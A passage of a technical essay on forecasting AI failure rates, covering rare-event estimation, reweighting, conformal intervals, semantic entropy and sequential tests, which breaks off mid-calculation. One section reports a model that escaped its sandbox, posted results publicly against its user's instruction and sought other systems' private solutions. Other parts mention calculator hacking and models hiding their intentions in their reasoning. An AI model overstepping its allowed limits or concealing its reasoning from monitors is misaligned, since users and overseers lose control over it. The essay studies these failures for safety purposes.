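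Williams and colleagues list changes that could make live conversations differ from the records, including new applications, third-party tools, world events and seasons. A developer who keeps a full year of records can correct for many seasonal changes, but not for a tool that nobody has used yet. Reweighting the records also cannot add kinds of conversation the study excluded, such as those with attached files.

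A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much of the current mix of cases a sample has missed. If N₁ kinds of case appear exactly once in a sample of N cases, the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind is about N₁/N.

A case that is the only one of its kind in the sample would have been new to a developer who had seen only the other cases. This is true of N₁ of the N cases, so N₁/N estimates how often one more case will be new.

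Suppose a developer sorts 100,000 conversations by topic and finds 400 topics that occur only once. About 0.4% of further conversations should then concern topics missing from the sample. For a service that sends ten million replies a day, that is about 40,000 replies. The estimate does not identify the missing topics or show how often the model fails on them. It also depends on how the developer defines a topic, and would be 100% if every conversation counted as its own topic.

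The Good–Turing estimate fails when the world changes, because it relies on new cases coming from the same source as past ones. Suppose a large bank collapses overnight and 5% of the next morning's questions are about it. The estimate from last month's records would still be 0.4%. A developer can use the estimate to judge whether a sample is too small to represent last month's traffic, but not to predict how much tomorrow's traffic will differ.

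### Users who adapt to the new system

A bank's collapse changes what users send, whichever model is in use. Releasing a new model can also change what they send. OpenAI expects this with any new model, especially if users adapt to its new abilities.

Suppose 1% of the requests sent to an old coding model are hard. The model fails 3,000 times per 100,000 hard requests and 30 times per 100,000 easy ones, so its overall rate is about 60 per 100,000. A new model fails a third as often on both kinds, so a simulation on the old requests correctly gives an overall failure rate of about 20 per 100,000.

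Users then discover that the new model can often do hard work, and hard requests rise to 20% of the total. The actual failure rate is then 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10, or 208 per 100,000. The new model is better at both kinds of request, but it fails about ten times as often as forecast and more than three times as often as the old model did.

Perdomo and colleagues described this kind of feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their central point that when people act on predictions, they change the distribution the predictions describe. Let D(X) be the distribution of cases that arises once model X is in use. A developer has records from D(old) but needs the failure rate on D(new), which nobody can sample before release.

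Perdomo and colleagues also defined a stable point, at which a model's predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them. A chatbot may reach a similar point after its users settle into habits. Its recent conversations are then a good guide to how people will use the same model next month, but a new model may change those habits again.

Deploying a model can change both the outcomes it predicts and the inputs it receives. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as an intervention and studies cases in which a prediction changes the outcome for the person it concerns. With chatbots, the effect on inputs is more obvious, because users change their requests in response to the model.

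Researchers disagree about how to handle feedback. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can influence social outcomes and still predict them well, though an accurate predictor may also lead to very bad outcomes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to treating feedback as a technical problem with a stable solution, and calls instead for institutions to stay continuously involved. Neither approach gives a developer records that show how people will use a model they have never tried.

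In the OpenAI study, changing the prefixes altered no failure rate by more than about 2.5×, but the models were similar.

### Failures that build up over a long task

Replaying one reply also leaves out the effects of the new model's own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance 10.6 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in the simulated conversations, while GPT-5.4 wrote them in live use. Encouragement that built up over several of GPT-5.4's replies could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the change of prefixes accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 and the actual rate was about three times the forecast. The researchers do not test this explanation.

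The problem is greater for agents because one task may involve hundreds of actions. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each action, its chance of making at least one over 500 actions is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent, but an early mistake can alter the files that the agent uses later, and an agent that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle has more opportunities to do something its user did not want.

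OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. The company gave some employees access to a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods, and this limited use revealed failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. The model acted outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it was supposed to work. It published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

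OpenAI attributes these failures to the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Records of the earlier models would therefore contain few examples of what happens when a model keeps trying. OpenAI also found that each action could look acceptable on its own even though the actions together led to a result no one would have approved.

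OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

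Replaying known incidents is useful for testing a repair, but it is weak evidence about failures that have not happened yet. OpenAI also notes that the model might not repeat its original action in a replay, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. OpenAI does not state in the post whether a deployment simulation was among the evaluations that missed the failures, so the case is not direct evidence against that method. But OpenAI did learn about new failures from use after its tests had missed them.

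### Failures that the audit does not recognise

A simulation may produce a new failure many times without anyone noticing. The threshold of 1 in 35,000 depends on the audit finding every type of failure that appears at least ten times. If the audit recognises only one instance in ten, and still needs ten recognised instances to identify a type, a failure would have to be ten times as common, or 1 in 3,500, to have the same chance of detection. If the audit recognises no instances, a larger sample won't help.

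The calculator-hacking case is the only evidence that the audit can find a new failure. The audit also searched only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. Misreading a new date format would be an ordinary mistake, so the audit might not report it however often it happened.

Dishonesty is a different problem because the graders often rely on the model's chain of thought to detect it. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The graders could then miss lies they now catch.

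Other failures appear only across many replies. Suppose a chatbot recommends the same mountain path to 50,000 people on the same morning. A grader that reads one reply at a time may correctly judge each recommendation reasonable, even as the path becomes dangerously crowded. Detecting the problem requires counting the recommendations across all the replies.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco failed in a similar way on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

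Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) shows that the company had anticipated dark traffic signals and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns to cross. A car could also ask staff to confirm that its decision was safe. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies.

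The backlog shows that Waymo's confirmation process did not have enough capacity for so many requests at once, though Waymo does not say outright that it had failed to plan for them. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the process dated from the company's early deployment.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, almost every car gets an immediate answer. If 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. In this invented example, the delay depends on the total number of requests, even if every car and staff member behaves as usual.

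Replaying past drives one at a time would not have revealed this failure. A recording of a car at a single broken traffic light would show it stop, perhaps ask for confirmation, receive a prompt answer and drive on. To reproduce the failure, the simulation would have needed many cars asking for help at once and a limited number of people to answer them.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also describes robotaxis blocking one another. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

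Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., told cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later began updating the fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

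That update addressed the condition that had just caused trouble. In July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported another case of gridlock involving Waymo cars, this time during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor called for statewide autonomous vehicle standards covering major events as well as emergencies.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

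One way to estimate failures that ordinary sampling would miss is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it will show a particular failure. A query that has so far produced only harmless replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so the researchers can estimate the risk before they see a failure.

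They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for constants a and b. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

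For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The corresponding values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.89 for the riskiest query in 100,000, or an elicitation probability of about 2%. Someone who repeated that query 50 times would expect to get one harmful reply.

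Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It forecast too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for extrapolation from the ten highest scores.

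This method helps developers decide whether a failure may become a problem when a model has many more users. But the forecast depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and the test may be too small to show how the most extreme cases behave. Developers must also specify the failure in advance and assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that using queries from a limited trial could reduce differences between the two, but would not account for later changes in live queries.

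Developers can also sample risky cases more often and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future deployment simulations. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, but only in the 0.1% that concern chemistry. Its rate within those conversations is 1 in 10,000. If the developer replays 100,000 of them, about ten failures should appear, compared with 0.01 in 100,000 conversations drawn from all topics. Multiplying the chemistry rate by 0.1% gives the overall rate.

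However, the developer has to know which conversations are risky. If the same failure also occurs in a group the developer leaves out, the estimate will be too low. The developer also needs enough records. If chemistry conversations make up 0.1% of traffic, finding 100,000 different ones would require a collection of about 100 million conversations.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's replies instead of the users' requests. They make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal calculations to make harmful replies more likely. They then draw k replies from this version. If p(x) is the probability that the original model would write reply x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk is

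(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Suppose the unsafe version writes each harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, and 50 of its 500 replies are harmful. Each of those 50 counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful replies among 500. In the researchers' tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

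The correction works only if the unsafe version can produce every reply the original can, a requirement called shared support. Angell and colleagues can ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's. They rely on a judge, usually another model, to decide which replies are harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimate. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internal calculations to use their form of steering.

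The basic estimate also covers only one query, and the researchers found that even innocuous rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. So they combine estimates for many queries and use extreme value theory to predict the risk from untested ones. The tested queries must still represent those that users will send, which is hard to ensure for a tool that nobody has used yet.

Wu and Hilton studied a way to search for unusual inputs that trigger a rare output. Their method favours inputs likely to produce that output, then corrects for the bias. They tested it on three small models, using artificial text whose exact probability they could calculate. They tried to measure probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 65,000 model runs per estimate. The search performed better than ordinary sampling, but if it finds no triggering input, it is likely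 to give an estimate of zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs. The method also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real conversations. Wu and Hilton avoided the search for a triggering input by fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it. This was less accurate overall in their tests, and the 2026 paper finds that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

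### Invented scenarios

When the records contain no relevant case, a developer can invent one. Before a chatbot gains access to users' calendars, testers can create fake calendars and try to make the chatbot reveal the private appointments in them. They can also extend an invented conversation over many turns or give an agent a task that lasts for days. A robotaxi company can simulate 1,000 cars sending requests for help at once, as might happen during a power cut.

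Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Cyprus Mail, argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake may block roads and interrupt communications as well as cut the power, so a test based only on recordings of the December blackout would be too narrow.

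Invented scenarios can still miss failures if nobody has thought of the relevant condition or if the simulated people and equipment respond unrealistically. A test with 1,000 waiting cars will be falsely reassuring if the simulated staff answer as quickly as real staff do on a normal day. Language models may also recognise an invented conversation as a test, as GPT-5.2 almost always did with the conventional evaluations in OpenAI's study.

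As with the generated flooded roads, a forecast rate depends on how often each scenario will occur. Electricity companies' records of past power cuts can help estimate this. For requests that only a new feature will make possible, the developer has to guess the frequency until people start using the feature.

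## Widening uncertainty intervals as a warning

Once people start using a new feature, the developer can measure what they ask instead of guessing. This data may show that the evidence for the forecast is weaker than it seemed, even before the developer has enough graded replies to check the forecast directly. Three measures of uncertainty can widen at this stage, each for a different reason.

| Measure | What widens it | What the developer must measure live |
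|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval of the reweighted forecast | Users send more requests of kinds that are rare in the records | Inputs only |
| Spread among models or repeated answers | The models or answers disagree | Extra answers to live inputs, without grades |
| Adaptive conformal interval (a prediction interval based on past errors) | Recent predictions were wrong | The true outcomes |

### Reweighting the forecast to live use

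After release, the developer can reweight the simulated replies to match the requests users actually send. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell live inputs from recorded ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being live, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of live and recorded inputs, p = 0.9 means a weight of 9.

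Statisticians express the precision lost through unequal weights as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

If all the weights are equal, this is the actual number of replies. If one reply has all the weight, it is 1.

Suppose a developer replays 200,000 prefixes and finds 20 failures. The forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15. Medical questions were 1% of the records but are now 18% of live traffic, so each medical reply gets a weight of 18 and every other reply about 0.83. This reduces the effective sample size to about 51,000, roughly a quarter of the original. If the reweighted rate is still 10 per 100,000, the interval widens to about 3 to 23, the same as for 5 failures in 50,000 replies. It widens because the records contain few examples of what users now ask, not because the model has become worse.

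This calculation is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula depends only on the weights, not on the quantity the developer wants to estimate. With 200,000 equal weights, the effective sample size is 200,000 whether the failure occurs once in a thousand replies or once in ten million, though the sample is almost useless for estimating the rarer failure.

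Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that depends on the quantity being estimated. For failure rates, this means applying the same formula to the failed replies alone, which gives an effective number of failures. Suppose 2 of the 20 failures were medical. Reweighting raises the forecast to about 25 per 100,000, and those two failures account for 71% of it. The effective number of failures is only about 4, so the interval runs from roughly 7 to 65, much wider than the overall effective sample size would suggest.

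The interval can also stay narrow when the forecast is badly wrong. Suppose 5% of live requests use a new calendar feature and the rest are just like the records. No recorded request resembles the calendar requests (the problem of missing support), so they add no weight to any simulated reply. The weights stay equal, the effective sample size stays at 200,000 and the interval stays at 6 to 15. If the model fails on 1% of calendar requests, or 1,000 per 100,000, and on 10 per 100,000 of the rest, the actual rate is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10, or 59.5 per 100,000.

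The classifier's probabilities may still provide a warning. In one experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities from one type of classifier at 0.99 because it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite weight. A developer who does the same should count the live inputs that reach the cap, because some of them may have no counterpart in the records.

Reweighting also cannot reveal fidelity errors, such as the one Williams and colleagues blamed for their calculator-hacking forecast, because it leaves the simulated environment unchanged.

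### Disagreement among models and repeated answers

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The training data push the models towards the same answer on familiar inputs but leave more room for them to differ on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can be a sign of missing knowledge.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability across the possible answers. It is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. The developer isolates disagreement within the ensemble by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average.

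Suppose five models estimate the probability that a reply breaks a rule. If each gives 50%, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the difference is zero. The case is ambiguous, but the estimates agree. If three models give 99% and two give 1%, the average prediction is about 60%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.89 bits.

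Training several large language models for this purpose would be very expensive. Developers can instead ask one model the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers, since two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does this with a second model, which places two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in each group serves as that group's probability in the entropy formula, and the result is called semantic entropy.

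*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen 0.5B, first answered a multiple-choice question with D and gave that answer almost all the probability. The correct answer was B. When the researchers sampled five answers, they got D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.922 bits. This was above the alarm level of 1.343, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly.

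Repeated answers provide weaker evidence than an ensemble because they all come from one model. If that model learned a false claim, it may repeat the claim every time.

### Intervals set by past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors the system has already made. For example, software might predict how far a pedestrian will be from the kerb in two seconds. Engineers test it on 99 recorded cases that they did not use in training, then sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th error. If that error is one metre, the interval for each new case is the prediction plus or minus one metre.

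The error for a new case from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, counting itself, so the new case has a 90% chance of falling within the interval. For n recorded cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the engineers use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They do not need to know how the software works, but the recorded and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

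This basic interval doesn't widen when conditions change, because the engineers fix its width beforehand. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, repeating the experiment on 5,000 random divisions of the data. The intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time under familiar conditions, but 82.2% of the time after the inputs shifted, and they were no wider after the shift.

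Weighting the past errors to match the new inputs brought coverage back to 90.8%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes this method as the standard tool for such shifts. The method requires no live outcomes, so the interval can widen before anyone knows whether the predictions were right. However, it works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

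The weighted method also handles a single unusual input more cautiously than the reweighted forecast. It adds one imaginary case with an infinite error and gives that case the new input's weight. With 999 recorded cases of average weight 1 and a target of 90% coverage, an input with a weight above 111 gets an unbounded interval.

Another approach is to adjust the width after each live outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set err(t) to 1 if the interval for case t missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. They then update the miss rate that they will use to calculate the next interval:

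α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate and γ controls the speed of adjustment. A lower α(t) produces a wider interval.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each success raises α(t) by 0.002 and each miss lowers it by 0.018. One miss in ten leaves it where it started. If α(t) starts at 0.1 and six predictions in a row miss, it falls as follows:

0.100 → 0.082 → 0.064 → 0.046 → 0.028 → 0.010 → −0.008

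Once α(t) is negative, the interval is unbounded, so in the driving example it includes every possible position of the pedestrian. An unbounded interval cannot miss, so α(t) then rises by 0.002 per case until the interval is bounded again. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. At that value, it would take 23 successive misses to produce an unbounded interval. The smaller γ makes the width steadier but slower to respond.

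They prove that over T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(Tγ)

whatever the data. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the difference after 10,000 cases is at most 1.8 percentage points. But this applies only to the average over the whole series. Pedestrian predictions could miss far more than 10% of the time at night if they missed less often by day.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed much more often than intended, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method had clearly failed on them. However, they report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined.

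This kind of widening happens after errors, so it depends on learning the outcomes. A car's sensors can show where a pedestrian went two seconds later, and a stock's next price arrives the following day. But a chatbot's developer may never learn that an answer was wrong unless somebody checks it.

The method is also poorly suited to rare failures. If a model fails 20 times per 100,000 replies, always predicting "no failure" is correct 99.98% of the time, and still 99.8% of the time if the failure rate rises tenfold. A prediction set with 90% coverage would not need to widen, even though the increase could be serious.

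### Whether uncertainty rises with error

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an influential early study, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data, with mixed results. The main image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated with every method as the distortion increased.

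Ensembles performed best, and combining five models was enough to get most of the benefit. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on known cases, worked well on familiar images but much less well under strong distortion. When Ovadia and colleagues gave models trained on handwritten digits a completely different set of images, most methods produced confident answers.

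Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain one way this can happen. ReLU networks are a common type of neural network whose score for each answer eventually changes at a constant rate as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose the scores for two possible answers start equal, then one rises by 2 at each step and the other by 1. After ten steps the gap is 10, and the network gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%, without any new evidence for it.

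A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that receives most of the probability when an input is far from the training data. The straight-line argument requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to a language model whose inputs are ordinary words. Language models can be confidently wrong for other reasons.

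One reason is that models learn common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. With five answers to each question, average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. This difference was too small to be much use. A randomly chosen incorrect answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

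Semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer has the same meaning, but *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets the answers were wrong in nearly half of such cases. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests also checking the probability the model gave to its own words, which might be low even when its answers agree. But *Do small language models know what they don't know?* found that small models often gave each word or word fragment of a wrong answer a probability above 0.999, so the extra check would miss those errors too.

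Studies of language models' stated confidence have found similar problems. In tests on unfamiliar data, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies overconfidence as the main calibration failure of Mistral-7B, a small model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning models on languages and subjects that differed from those used for calibration. When the language changed, its best method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.14 to 0.08. But another version, which had worked well on familiar data, did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

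Even good calibration does not guarantee a useful warning. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are correct, but its confidence is no help in finding the wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) found that some methods had low calibration error but predicted failures poorly.

Conformal prediction can fail even when users' questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It varied two settings that a developer might change to run a model more cheaply or adjust its style: the numerical precision of the model's calculations, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. Three precision settings and four temperatures gave 12 combinations.

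The researchers aimed for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and live use had the same settings. When live use had one low-temperature combination of settings and calibration used the other 11, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination averaged 50.8%. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the model's most likely answers, which can push the correct answer out of the set.

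The effect varied widely. Average coverage under mismatched settings was 82.7% on CommonsenseQA, but it stayed within a few points of the target on a test of phone commands. In some cases coverage exceeded the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser could restore coverage by using the most cautious threshold from all 12 combinations, but this made the prediction sets larger.

Some evidence supports using uncertainty as a warning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes an uncertainty-based monitor that detected worsening performance in models that predict numbers better than earlier methods did. A rise in uncertainty is a good reason to investigate, but low uncertainty is weak evidence that a system is working well.

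### Harmless widening and confident errors

Some intervals widen only because there is less data. If 1,000 overnight replies contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 300 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 for a busy hour with 100,000 replies and no failures.

The interval can also widen harmlessly when users bring a new language. Suppose Portuguese rises from 0.1% of requests to 5% after a launch in Portugal. Each recorded Portuguese request gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size of 200,000 replays falls to about 59,000. The interval widens even if the model answers Portuguese questions as well as English ones. If older records contain more Portuguese conversations, the developer can replay them to narrow the interval again.

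Semantic entropy may rise too, because the software that groups answers may be worse at recognising equivalent meanings in Portuguese. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used a multilingual system to group answers and relied on native speakers to help choose how similar two answers must be to be grouped together. Without such a check, a developer might mistake five wordings of the same answer for five different answers. Requests with many good answers, such as suggesting names for a cat, also produce high entropy when the AI system is working properly.

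The opposite case is more dangerous. After postage prices rise, a chatbot with no access to current prices gives the old price five times out of five, so its semantic entropy is zero. An ensemble trained on the same old data would agree with it, and the reweighted forecast would not change. An adaptive conformal interval would widen only after someone compared the answers with the new price.

### Setting alarm levels from the simulation

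An entropy of 1.9 bits may be normal for travel advice and unusual for arithmetic. The developer can learn what is normal by calculating the entropy of the simulated replies. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses a similar approach for disagreement between models. Its monitor records baseline disagreement on familiar data and is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data makes the model perform worse.

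Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the entropy that only 1% of simulated replies exceed. After release, the developer measures the entropy of replies to a random sample of 10,000 live requests each day. If nothing has changed, about 100 replies should exceed the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 10, so an alarm at 130 would rarely be false on any one day. If a new feature accounts for 5% of requests and half of its replies exceed the threshold, the expected count rises to 345, with 250 from the new feature and 95 from the other requests.

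This calculation assumes that ordinary days are similar. But failure rates in the study by Williams and colleagues varied considerably within a single deployment, and entropy may too. The developer should therefore calculate the count for each week of the records and set the alarm above their normal range. Checking every day also increases the chance of a false alarm, which a sequential test can control.

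The developer can set the alarm level for the reweighted forecast based on the decision it has to make. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations and the developer wants the upper end of its interval to stay below 20. That requires about eight failures, which at the forecast rate means an effective sample size of 80,000. If a change in live traffic reduces the effective sample size below that, the old simulation is no longer precise enough, and the developer needs to replay more conversations of the kinds that have become common.

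The simulated and live systems must also use the same settings. Otherwise, a change in temperature could trigger the alarm or hide a real problem. Before release, the developer can check this on the current model by replaying its own conversations and comparing the simulated entropy with the live entropy.

The graded simulation can show which failures the alarm is likely to detect. If the 1% of replies with the highest entropy include 40% of the replies with fabricated facts but only 1% of the lies about tools, entropy is useful for detecting fabrication but no better than chance at detecting those lies.

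## Early departures from the forecast failure rate

The most direct check on a forecast is to grade replies from live use and count the failures. This can show that a model is failing more often than predicted, whereas high entropy or a wide interval can only suggest it. The hard part is deciding how many early failures justify an alarm.

Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with about 700,000 conversations sampled from day 7 to day 21 after release, and extracted the outcomes only once that period was over. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy when no quick decision is needed. A developer who wants an early warning has to start with the first replies and keep checking, and repeated checks make ordinary statistical tests unreliable.

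### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance and checks once. A developer who instead checks every day, using all the data so far, and raises an alarm at the first significant result has a higher chance of a false alarm. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the count of failures will drift above and below its expected value, and a single unlucky day is enough to trigger an alarm. With a standard two-sided test, ten equally spaced checks give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and 100 checks give about 37%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

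Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated yes-or-no outcomes to show that repeated checks raise the chance of an error. They used a standard lower confidence bound designed to exceed the true value 10% of the time. It kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as outcomes arrived, the share of runs with at least one error quickly rose above 10%.

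One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks. Allowing 5% for the first check and halving the allowance each time leaves only 0.01% for the tenth, while a slower decline leaves 0.06%. Both schemes limit false alarms, but they make real failures harder to detect because they don't account for how strongly the checks depend on one another. Tuesday's total, for example, includes all of Monday's data.

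### Multiplying the evidence

A sequential test avoids this problem because its false-alarm rate already allows for a check after every reply. The simplest version compares two possible failure rates, the forecast p₀ and a higher rate p₁. The evidence starts at 1. After each graded reply, the developer multiplies it by the probability of the result under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀:

- after a failure, by p₁/p₀;
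- after any other reply, by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

The developer raises the alarm if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100.

To see why this works, suppose the forecast is correct. A failure then has probability p₀ and any other result has probability 1 − p₀, so the average multiplier is

p₀ × p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = p₁ + 1 − p₁ = 1

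The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays a fair game and cannot borrow. If more than one such gambler in 100 reached £100 and stopped there, the gamblers' average holding would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game. So by this argument, known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

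### How soon the alarm would come

The study's largest forecast error provides a realistic example: for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the realised rate was 35.2. The calculation below treats the forecast as exact and assumes the developer knew which higher rate to test for. It is an illustration, since Williams and colleagues did not run such a test.

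Each failure multiplies the evidence by 35.2/1.7, or 20.7. Each reply without a failure reduces it very slightly, so that 1,000 of them in a row multiply it by about 0.72. If the true rate is 35.2, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

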